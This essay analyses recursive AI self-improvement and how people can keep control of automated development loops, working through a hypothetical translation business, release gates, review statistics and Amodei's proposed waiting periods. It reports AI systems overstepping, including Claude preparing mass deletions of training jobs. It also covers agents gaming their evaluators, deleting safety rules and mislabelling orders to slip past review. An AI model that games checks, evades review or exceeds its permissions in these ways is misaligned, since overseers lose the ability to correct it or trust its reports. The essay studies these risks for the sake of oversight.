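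Judging control requires a different boundary, which one can find by tracing decisions backwards from a newly installed component. One identifies what determined that this component would be installed, adds those parts to the system, and does the same for each of them until the trail reaches somebody who could have decided otherwise and had grounds for doing so. In the translation business, the trail runs from the translator to the orchestrator, its test and the supplier's development service, and it never reaches the owners. The "self" is then all of those parts, even though another company owns the supplier. If the supplier's staff review each order and sometimes refuse, the trail ends with them instead. At Anthropic it ends with the people who approve a release, provided they could have refused and had grounds for doing so.

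Rohin Shah made a related point in the debate over Ngo's comments on Drexler. He thought a trained system was poorly described as having long-term preferences, because it mostly carries out learned behaviour and can't easily adjust when circumstances change. He found it more reasonable to model the training process and its product together as having preferences. The same applies to commissioning. A legal translator that muddles indemnity clauses will go on muddling them, but if a loop replaces it whenever it fails, the combined system will keep finding new ways to satisfy the tester, much as an agent finds new ways to reach a goal.

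On this view the preference comes from the evaluator, so, oddly, a loop with a fixed evaluator behaves more like an agent with a lasting goal than a loop that can replace everything does, because it moves in the same direction every round. That consistency is an advantage if people chose the evaluator well, but otherwise the loop will keep moving in the wrong direction.

Salvaggio is more sceptical of the word "self". He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl. In his view, something has to supply a signal about what is better and something has to revise that signal, and copies of one model are too alike to do this for each other. As evidence he cites a summer 2026 study in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished human papers. The agents could build and run experiments, but they didn't recognise when an approach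 had failed and they needed to start again.

This is a good argument against expecting much from a system that learns only from itself. It doesn't count against the equivalence, because a system can take in outside information while making all its own decisions. The translation business gets fresh evidence every month from customers who dispute their contracts, but it would still have no outside direction if it never consulted its owners. In the notation above, Salvaggio's warning is about a loop without x, while the question of control is about a loop without h.

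### What separate parts still make possible

A system of services has some practical advantages over a single program, even when the same equation describes both, because someone could intervene at the connections between services.

A component is easier to inspect when it arrives as a finished product. Bai and colleagues froze each robot skill before its final exam and drew the exam layouts only afterwards, so the skill's author could not have prepared for them. To pass, a skill had to succeed in at least 95% of attempts with no safety stops. No version passed on the hardest task, where each succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 attempts but triggered 3 to 16 safety stops. Before each use, a digital fingerprint confirmed that the skill was still the one that had passed. The frozen skills that Bai and colleagues measured succeeded on 148 of 150 new layouts when run by code alone. However, they also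 found that skill authors with access to the computer's command line read the work of other development runs when nothing stopped them.

Rival suppliers can give owners a second opinion, as Drexler proposed. A program that edits itself could generate several candidate edits, but it normally has no independent critic.

Ordering, building and delivering a component also takes time, during which someone may notice a problem, and owners who keep the old version can restore it. Rollback isn't unique to services, since the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its working ancestors in an archive. It becomes harder once components have ordered other components. In the forty-line example, restoring the first planner would leave the business with the tester and builder that the second planner had ordered. The owners would have to restore all three, and they could not take back the contracts the business had already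 delivered.

These advantages are opportunities for people to intervene, and they only help if somebody uses them. An orchestrator that may install components without delay, choose a single supplier and delete old versions has none of them, even if it is still modular.

### A closed loop can be slow

Whether a loop is closed is a separate question from whether it is fast, although accounts of an intelligence explosion usually assume both. Two fully closed loops can be compared by measuring capability on a natural logarithmic scale, where a gain of 0.10 multiplies capability by about 1.105.

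In one loop, the first round gains 0.10 and each later round gains a fifth less than the one before. The total can never exceed

0.10 + 0.08 + 0.064 + … = 0.10 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

which multiplies capability by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The loop could run for a century without a human decision and never get past that. In the other loop every round gains 0.10, so 50 rounds gain 5 and multiply capability by e⁵, or about 148.

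After three rounds, the two loops have multiplied capability by about 1.28 and 1.35. With any noise in the measurements, an observer could not tell which loop would stall and which would take off. For comparison, RSIFlow ran for five rounds.

A loop's speed in calendar time also depends on how long each round takes. If the more productive loop needs a week per round, it finishes its 50 rounds in about a year. A week of human review after each round would extend that to about two years, but if the reviewers approved everything, the final result would be the same. The delay would then be useful only if someone made use of the extra time.

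Nor does a loop have to be closed to speed up. Burtsev's reproduction number is

R = χa / σ

where a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With a = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, R is 0.75 and improvements die away. If the laboratory gets better at putting AI's results to use and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and they amplify. Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but it doesn't mean the absence of human decisions. He notes that people can stay heavily involved while χ is high, if they evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently. A well-run laboratory could cross the threshold with people making every important choice.

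In Burtsev's model, feedback can matter a good deal even when R stays below 1. In one illustrative run, it shortened the time to a chosen level of capability from 24 years to about 21, and to a higher level from 96 years to 74. If improvements take τ years to return as better research, the extra progress from an improvement can grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ, however much computing power the laboratory adds. With R at 1.5, that progress doubles every ten months or so at the fastest if the delay is six months, and about every twenty if the delay is a year. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ well enough to say where any real laboratory stands, so the model is better for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting.

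Evidence about whether loops get better at improving is also thin. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate claims about a finished system from claims about the process that made it. To test whether an improver has itself improved, they recommend a *swap test*, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget and compares what they produce. Showing that improvement compounds would take repeated swap tests with growing gains. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four compared earlier and later versions under those conditions. Of the 90 studies of self-improving systems they examined, only 22% had run the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

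Without such tests, a loop can appear to improve a system when it doesn't. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while its accuracy on hidden answers stayed the same. More often the gain is real but doesn't indicate whether another will follow. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 revising the harness around Moonshot's Kimi K3, which raised its score on a command-line benchmark from 69 to 79 of 89 tasks. The report on the work doesn't show whether the revised system was better at finding its next improvement.

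### The five-level scale

The best-known attempt to grade self-improvement confirms that closure and speed need separate measures, and adds a third quantity. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sorts systems into five levels. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), in *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), summarises them:

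- *Level 1*: the AI carries out improvements that people designed.
- *Level 2*: it finds its own strategies for improving.
- *Level 3*: it decides what experience it needs.
- *Level 4*: it turns feedback from real use into lasting changes.
- *Level 5*: it changes how later systems search for solutions, evaluate results and organise research, and passes those changes on.

According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), the researchers classified 491 papers, placing 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. Bai and colleagues place their robot skills at the first three levels of a matching scale, which they credit to Duan and colleagues.

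The scale measures how much of the improvement process an AI performs, not whether anyone outside can overrule it. As The Rundown AI notes, people can set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control resources and veto releases even at Level 5. By the descriptions above, hyperagents belong at Level 5 because their meta agents rewrite the procedure that produces improvements, but researchers kept control of their objective and evaluator. The original translation business, which only ordered better translators based on customers' disputes, would reach Level 4. It had less outside direction than the hyperagents, though, because no person there decided anything after choosing the line of business.

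The published levels also stop short of what ifanr describes as the most radical version of the idea, in which AI would propose its own goals, change the evaluation methods and rewrite the underlying logic of improvement. That version is much closer to the case in which F is empty and h has disappeared.

Other scales use similar labels to measure different things. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Level 5 requires an independent evaluator to find, under controlled conditions, that each update brings a larger gain than the last. A loop could meet that requirement even if people approved every step, and a closed loop would fail it if its gains shrank. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by grading only the evidence for improvement, from changes that last for one task to a demonstrably better improver. It reports human involvement and the evaluator's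 independence separately. An orchestrator might therefore score low on improvement but still need close attention if nobody outside it has a say in what it installs.

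## Limits on what an orchestrator may order, test and install

People can keep control of a highly automated loop if there are some decisions it cannot make. In the version of the translation business where the orchestrator may order planners and tests as well as translators, it can make every decision. The owners could limit what it orders, tests, spends and installs. Each limit has a drawback, and the orchestrator could bypass several of them unintentionally.

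### Separate parties to order, build, judge and install

Suppose the orchestrator may still order a better legal translator, but an outside supplier builds it, a testing firm hired by the owners judges it, and a release manager puts it into service. The orchestrator can choose which weakness to fix but can no longer declare it fixed. This arrangement causes delays, and customers keep receiving muddled indemnity clauses while a finished replacement waits for approval.

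How much this helps depends on how independent the parties are. If the supplier misses 10% of serious faults and the testing firm independently misses 10% of those, 1% reach customers. If the testing firm tends to miss the same faults as the supplier, as many as 10% could reach customers.

The parties also need separate sources of information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The checking model sees the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the check became worse at spotting actions that went beyond the request. The release manager could likewise read the owners' instructions, the order and the test results, but not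 the orchestrator's recommendation.

Authority also becomes harder to trace when one agent instructs another. A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request would normally go, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the orchestrator issues the instruction, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. The translation business needs a similar check on outgoing orders. Owners who ask for fewer disputes haven't agreed to send every customer's files to a supplier, but a supplier who receives such an order can't tell whether the owners approved it.

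Anthropic's check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up proposed code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Vague instructions from the owners would cause the same problem for anyone checking the orchestrator's orders.

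### How much of a winning score is luck

An independent judge matters more as the number of candidates grows, because luck contributes more to the top score. Suppose the supplier delivers 100 legal translators whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test adds a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, because some translators happen to suit the contracts in the test.

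The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The best of 100 normally distributed scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so only about half of the winner's 3.5, or 1.8, is quality.

If s is the standard deviation of quality and e that of the error, then on average

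winning score = κ √(s² + e²)

quality of the winner = κ s² / √(s² + e²)

where κ depends only on the number of candidates. Making a test four times as long halves its random error.

| Candidates | Length of test | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | Standard | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | Standard | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Four times as long | 2.8 | 2.2 |

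Choosing the top scorer is still much better than choosing at random. But giving 100 candidates a longer test yields almost as good a translator as giving 1,000 candidates the standard test, and the winner's score is much closer to its true quality. The longer tests also take less work in total, and the supplier has 900 fewer translators to build.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. The loops reused one small test in every round and kept any rewrite that scored better on it. With 16 test questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, the system that revises an agent's instructions based on its past runs, showed a larger gap when it started from its own best program.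 With 16 questions, its scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The owners could fix much of this by retesting the winner on contracts that weren't used to choose it. In the example, its average score would fall from 3.5 to 1.8. In Hu and Tang's experiments, retesting on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm an improvement of two or three points, which would take a few hundred questions.

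### A stricter rule for accepting changes

Another remedy is to require more evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that works like a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the rule counts only those that exactly one of them solves. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version wins and shrinks by half each time it loses. The rule accepts the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

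In an experiment where no real improvement was possible, loops that kept anything with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. With the betting rule, they accepted almost none. Under that rule, RSIFlow's fourth-round retraining, which had 23 wins and 22 losses, would have finished with a stake of about 0.003.

But a strict rule rejects real improvements too. When Hu and Tang required a standard test of statistical significance, two models ended up 7 and 12 points worse on one task than with the simple rule. None of the stricter rules in their main study reliably improved whole runs. The owners of the translation business would probably gain more from a larger test than from a stricter rule on a small one.

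They can also measure how often their rule makes mistakes. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, a 2026 paper on agents that improve both harness and weights, uses separate acceptance tests for new harnesses and retrained models. It estimates that a harness with a true gain of 1 point passes 81% of the time, and one with a true loss of 1.5 points passes 10% of the time. If ten such harmful harnesses were tested, there is about a 65% chance that at least one would pass.

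### When the orchestrator also picks the test

All these calculations assume that the test was chosen before anyone saw the results. If the orchestrator can choose among 100 equally noisy tests, it can find one on which a translator of average quality scores about 2.5 entirely because of noise. It could do this in good faith, by trying several test designs and keeping the one that shows the clearest improvement.

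The choice of test also determines what counts as quality. Suppose half of the winner's 3.5 comes from vague wording that customers find hard to dispute, instead of luck. Neither a retest on new contracts nor a longer test would expose the problem, because the translator would be just as vague and would score 3.5 again. The owners would find out only if they used a different kind of test, such as asking lawyers whether the translations were faithful.

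The owners therefore need to control both the objective and the evaluator. They could keep a set of contracts that the orchestrator never sees, pay lawyers to mark the translations, and tell the orchestrator only whether a candidate passed. Each verdict still gives the orchestrator a little information about what passes, so the owners have to keep replacing contracts, which costs money every month.

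*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) turns similar requirements into rules that a program enforces. The improving system can't edit the acceptance criteria, the tests must include fresh material, and a change must produce a strict gain that an external check confirms. The rules held for all 72 possible combinations of inputs to the program. This shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the tests measure what the owners care about.

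Sometimes the evaluator needs to change, such as when customers start sending a new kind of contract. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests scoring one frozen set of candidates with both the old and new evaluators, and comparing the results with a protected reference. The translation business could run both evaluators on 20 stored translators that its lawyers have already ranked. If the new evaluator gives high scores to translators that the lawyers ranked low, the owners should reject it, even if the orchestrator has good arguments for it.

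### What a fixed test can miss

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate, even one that nobody can tamper with, can accept every improvement and reject every other change if programs can be of any kind and run for any length of time. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Keeping the gate secret makes such a candidate harder to find, but it still exists.

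This is a worst case, and a time limit on tests prevents it, because the candidate can't finish running the gate before its own time is up. But the time limit creates a more ordinary problem. Suppose a program solves all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that is still too slow, so the score rises by one and the update passes the test. After ten updates the score is 10, but the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10.

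A translation test that covers only short contracts could miss the same kind of loss if each new translator did better on short contracts and worse on long ones. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a small test for each round and occasionally running a larger one. They also point out that their theorem doesn't cover gates that consult people, although this doesn't mean people make reliable judges.

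A good score can also hide the loss of a backup safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied an agent whose instructions contained four overlapping rules against using other people's login details. Deleting one rule did no visible harm while the others still worked, so acceptance tests let the deletion through. In one case, three deletions passed in a row, although the test checked for misuse every time. The agent then misused login details in only 2.5% of runs, but a weaker model given the same instructions did so in 57.5%. Stronger models did so in at most 5%, so the danger came from switching to a model that needed the missing rules.

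Longer tests made this worse in some cases. When safeguards interfered with the work, testing on more tasks made it easier to confirm that deleting them improved the score. With one such safeguard, all six systems stayed protected when the tests used 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection when the tests used 40. The table of translators above shows why owners would want longer tests, so they need another way to protect safeguards.

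So and colleagues tried two approaches. The first stopped the improvement process from editing the safety rules, and it also gave the best task performance among the systems that rewrote their instructions freely. The second tested each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time, to check that the rest still worked. This kept every system protected in the tests that deleted whole rules, but it did not detect when a rule stayed in place and became weaker. The translation business could keep its confidentiality rules in a file that only the owners can edit.

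### A list of permitted orders

The orchestrator could receive a list of what it may order, such as translators, terminology checkers and formatting tools. The list would leave out the orchestrator itself and any planner with the same powers, so a replaceable planner could not take over the business by this route. This would make a rule of roughly what Drexler expected from services anyway. He noted that no component of a design system he sketched had the task of improving its own structure.

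Orchestrators that revise their own methods seem to do better, as RSIFlow's did, so the restriction probably lowers performance. The owners could recover some of the benefit by ordering a new planner themselves every few months, after running their own tests.

A mathematical argument also supports limiting what a system can turn into. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concerns guarantees that what a system learns from limited data will carry over to new cases, whatever those cases are like. The paper proves that these guarantees still hold after self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the *capacity* of the systems the agent could become, meaning roughly how wide a range of patterns they can fit. It recommends accepting a change only if it improves test results by a set margin and keeps the system under a capacity limit. The permitted list could include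 a maximum size for each translator, though a modern model's size is only a rough guide to its capacity in this sense.

A list of what an orchestrator may order does little to limit it if any entry is too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line coding tool had given it standing permission to run certain commands. Many of these permissions covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Similarly, if the translation business permits "software tools", the orchestrator can order a planner by classifying it as a tool.

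The list should classify components by what their output can affect. A terminology checker that only returns corrected terms is harmless, but one that also recommends the next order is a planner if the orchestrator places that order automatically. A permitted retraining order could also change the planner if the planner shares weights with the component being retrained, so the owners need to keep the planner on a separate copy of the model that these orders can't change.

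### No commissioning by commissioned services

A supplier may want to order components of its own, such as a service that cleans up training data. If each service can place three further orders and this continues for four levels, one order from the orchestrator becomes 121. Owners who read only the first order see less than 1% of the total.

Banning suppliers from commissioning other services lets the owners see every order. AOrchestra has a simple version of this ban, since its sub-agents can't delegate. But suppliers then have to do everything themselves, even when another service would do it better. Drexler's services model depends heavily on development services using one another, so a complete ban would remove much of its appeal. The owners could instead let a supplier request a further order, which would go through the same checks as the original and come out of the same budget.

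The owners can easily enforce such a ban inside the business by removing the delegation tool from their own components, but they can't see whether an independent supplier hands the work to somebody else. A component that can write and run programs could also build a helper without ordering one. The ban therefore depends on restricting what components can run and which outside services they can contact.

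### Budgets that do not renew themselves

A fixed budget lets the owners decide whether the work continues. Suppose they give the orchestrator $20,000 and building a candidate costs $200. It can order 100 candidates before it has to ask for more and explain how it spent the money. If it could instead spend 5% of the company's revenue, its budget would renew automatically and grow with revenue, without the owners having to approve more.

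The budget may run out just when the business needs it, such as when a change in the law makes its contract translations unreliable. Because the budget is set in dollars, it also becomes looser as prices fall. If the cost of building a candidate halves, the same $20,000 pays for 200 candidates instead of 100, so a limit on computing time or on the number of candidates would be more stable.

A single budget for building and testing gives the orchestrator a reason to test less. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with the same total number of test calls but different test sizes. It collected 91 programs with 16 questions per test and nine with 256. The real gains on one task were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19 points, but the small test overstated the gain by 26.5 points, while the large one understated it by 1.9. An orchestrator that wanted impressive results would choose the small test, so the owners should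 set a separate budget for testing.

The number of refusals needs a limit too, because an orchestrator could keep resubmitting an order until somebody approves it. Anthropic stops its coding agent and calls in the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If a check misses 17% of bad requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. In practice an agent's attempts are often similar, so the check would tend to catch or miss all of them.

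### Releases that can be rolled back

The owners can also keep the power to undo an installation. The business would number each release and store everything in it, including the translators, prompts, tests and permissions. If a fault appeared, the owners could then return the whole business to an earlier release. This requires storage and regular practice at restoring releases, because an untested backup may not work.

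Restoring a single component is riskier, because it creates a combination that nobody has tested. The results of So and colleagues show how this could go wrong. Suppose the business cuts back its confidentiality rules while using a strong model, then has a problem with that model and returns to an older, weaker one. The older model was safe with the original rules but may not be with the reduced ones.

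Some changes also survive a rollback. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, deleting the records an agent learned a harmful skill from can leave the skill in place. The translation business would have to record which prompts, skills and models came from which data, so it could remove everything a bad batch of contracts had influenced.

Someone also has to notice that a rollback is necessary. If each release is half a point worse than the last and the test can detect only losses of 1.5 points or more, no comparison between consecutive releases will detect the decline, but after 20 releases the translators will be 10 points worse. Also comparing each new release with the first one would reveal the decline much sooner.

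### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Most of these limits take time or cost money, and competitors may not accept the delay. Drexler argued that people can oversee fast AI research without slowing it down, and distinguished three ways they can be involved. *Participation* means acting inside the development loop, for instance by approving each candidate, and it can cause delays. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching, for example, the flow of information, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that someone can intervene. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so development doesn't have to wait for them.

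The fixed objective and evaluator are forms of guidance, and a release manager who approves each installation is a participant. In Drexler's view, the owners could drop the release manager to save time and still control the direction.

But Drexler made this claim only about basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, because its products need not affect the outside world directly. He excluded applications, which would cover the translation business, and wrote that human guidance is "typically essential" to their value and safety. In design work he considered oversight part of the service, since the designer has to find out what people want.

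The difference matters because monitoring without delaying installation finds faults only after they have occurred. If the business installs a new translator every hour and a monitor needs a day to recognise a bad one, 24 versions will have gone into service by then. A research laboratory can throw the faulty versions away, but the translation business will already have sent their translations to customers.

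Research loops can also do damage directly. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand computing units and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. An automated check stopped it before anything ran. Reviewing the logs the next morning would have been too late to prevent the damage, so even in basic research, a few actions need a check that pauses the loop before they run.

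### A finger on the stop button

Richard Ngo doubted that light oversight would leave people in charge. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he predicted strong pressure to reduce human involvement for efficiency. Rohin Shah expected people to remain in the loop for nearly all important decisions, at least for a long time, and compared this to using a navigation app. He almost always follows its directions, but checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. He thought such checks wouldn't slow things down much, because the AI would do most of the thinking.

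Ngo replied that being "in the loop" in this sense was irrelevant, because the AI would act on its own while a person stood ready to stop it, much as a board oversees a chief executive today. Shah answered that people have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

Shah's reply is a fair comparison, but it doesn't show that a board directs the company's work. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it depends on the executive for much of its information and seldom chooses among products. The navigation app is an easier case than the translation business, because a driver can see a closed road without the app's help, while the business's owners can't spot a mistranslated clause in a language they don't read.

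Drexler's distinction between monitoring and guidance helps settle part of this dispute. Monitoring alone can prevent an outcome but can't select a better one. Guidance can, because owners who write the test determine which of the 100 translators wins, even if they never look at any of them. They direct the business as long as the test measures what they want. If the orchestrator writes the test and the owners only watch, Ngo's description is accurate.

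### Two hundred orders a week

Some orders will still need a person to review them. If the orchestrator places 200 such orders a week and each takes 30 minutes to review, the reviews take 100 hours, which is full-time work for two and a half people. A single reviewer working 40 hours would have 12 minutes for each order.

The reviewer could instead read a random 40% of the orders properly. This is a good way to find a repeated fault. If ten orders in a week have the same fault, the sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. But a single disastrous order has a 60% chance of going unread.

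A reviewer can also read a faulty order and miss the fault. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. At one point, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the faulty orders they read, the chance that they find at least one of the ten falls from 99.4% to 43%.

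The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But ordinary users also approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests many of them have stopped reading. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but people evidently pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

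The translation business could divide its 200 orders accordingly.

| Type of order | Orders per week | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes to translators | 180 | Owners' automatic test, plus 20 read at random for 30 minutes each | 10 |
| New kinds of component | 18 | One hour each | 18 |
| Proposals to change the planner or the test | 2 | Six hours each | 12 |

One person could do this review in 40 hours. The reviewer would spend the most time on the decisions that affect all later ones, and these can usually wait. Drexler similarly argues that in strategy, the quality of a decision tends to matter more than its speed.

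The orchestrator must not classify its own orders, because it could describe a new planner as a routine change or split it into ten small edits. A separate program could compare the components and their permissions before and after each change, and add up the edits over a month.

If the orchestrator gets faster and places 400 orders a week in the same proportions, the reviews will take 80 hours. The owners can then hire a second reviewer, read less of each order, or limit the orchestrator to as many orders as one person can review. A limit preserves the quality of the reviews but holds the loop to the reviewer's pace, which is the delay Drexler hoped to avoid.

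## Rules on AI systems building their successors

The owners of the translation business could drop any of these limits as soon as a rival pulled ahead, but a law would bind the rival too. In the second half of 2026, AI company employees, members of Congress and the heads of leading laboratories proposed rules or limits on the development of more powerful AI. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories should slow down enough for risk prevention to keep up. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that there were still no new laws.

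### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines US legislation based on five principles. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The last column of this table is an interpretation because Amodei published an outline, not a bill.

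| Principle | What a company could no longer do | Likely breach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Start training a frontier model, or using it internally, without assessing the risks | Skipping the assessment or hiding a serious incident |
| Testing and auditing | Decide alone whether a model is safe enough to train or release | Going ahead after the government has blocked it |
| Embedded evaluators | Choose what outsiders get to see | Refusing evaluators the access that employees have |
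| Speed limit | Put a much stronger model straight to work on its successors | Using it for that work before the wait is over |
| Pacing | Raise capability without matching gains in safety and security | Crossing a capability threshold without those gains |

The speed limit is the rule aimed most directly at commissioning. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Until it ended, a company could not use its newest model as a development service, but it could still train the next model using its staff and its older models.

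Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety and security work, and calls it an experiment. The exemption matters in practice because Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

### How much a wait slows the loop

A fixed wait hardly affects a slow loop but greatly restricts a fast one. The table shows how many generations of models a laboratory could build in a year if it did no work on the next model during each wait.

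| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

With a 90-day wait, a laboratory could build at most about four generations a year this way, even if AI cut the building time to almost nothing. With a 14-day wait, the maximum would be 26. The real delay would be shorter than the table suggests, because older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

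Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, the waits will have given humanity 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. Waits of 90 days would give 540 days, or about a year and a half. That is more useful, but longer waits would not address his main objection that a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

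Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Häggström therefore disagree mostly about how likely disaster is and whether one company's restraint would prevent it.

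Competition probably explains much of the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could lose most of its lead.

### What testers could learn in 90 days

A waiting period gives testers time to find rare faults. Suppose a new model seriously oversteps its instructions in one task out of 100,000. If testers run 5,000 tasks a day and recognise the fault whenever it occurs, they have about a 50% chance of seeing it within 14 days, 95% within 60 days and 99% within 90 days.

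However, those figures assume that the test tasks resemble the work the model will do later. The rule prevents testers from watching the model work on its real successor, so a fault that appears only in that work could go undetected however long the wait. For example, a model might choose training data that passes its own blind spots on to the next model. Testers could ask the model to train a small model instead, as RSIFlow's orchestrator did, but the results might not carry over to a much larger one. Testers also can't learn during the wait what the successor will be like, because it doesn't exist yet.

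A model can reach the end of a waiting period without having passed its tests. If nobody has set a standard in advance, the model starts work on day 91 whatever the testers have found. Amodei's outline addresses this by letting an agency extend the wait and letting the government block training. Neither power applies to Anthropic's voluntary wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen that wait over time, but only the company decides whether to do so.

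The evaluators would also need a way to report bad findings outside the company, because a company may redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. Parekh compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who can report confidential findings to a regulator without publishing them. A similar arrangement would protect commercial secrets while letting someone outside the company act on the evidence.

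### Ways around the wait

A big advantage of the waiting period as a legal rule is that it doesn't have to specify how much automation is too much. It depends on which model did the work, and access records could show that. Amodei describes AI's role in building AI as a "broad spectrum", from making calculations on chips more efficient to designing a successor with no human involvement. A rule based on that spectrum would have to set a limit somewhere along it.

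A law that requires a wait for "significantly" more capable models would still have to define "significantly". If it compared each model only with the one before it, a laboratory could build ten models in a row, each 5% better than the last, and end up 63% ahead without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

Rules on AI systems building their successors also have to define what counts as improving future models. Designing a training run obviously counts, unlike writing payroll software. Repairing a crashed computing cluster is harder to classify, because it speeds up every training run on the cluster. Safety research is also hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

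An older model could act as an orchestrator, directing the research and asking the new model for advice, just as the translation orchestrator buys work from a supplier. The laboratory could then truthfully say that the new model was not running its research, although the new model had supplied the ideas. The laboratory could also save the new model's answers and train on them later. To be effective, the rule would have to cover advice and stored outputs as well as direct use. The simplest way to enforce it would probably be to keep the new model off the research systems and record every exception.

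### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

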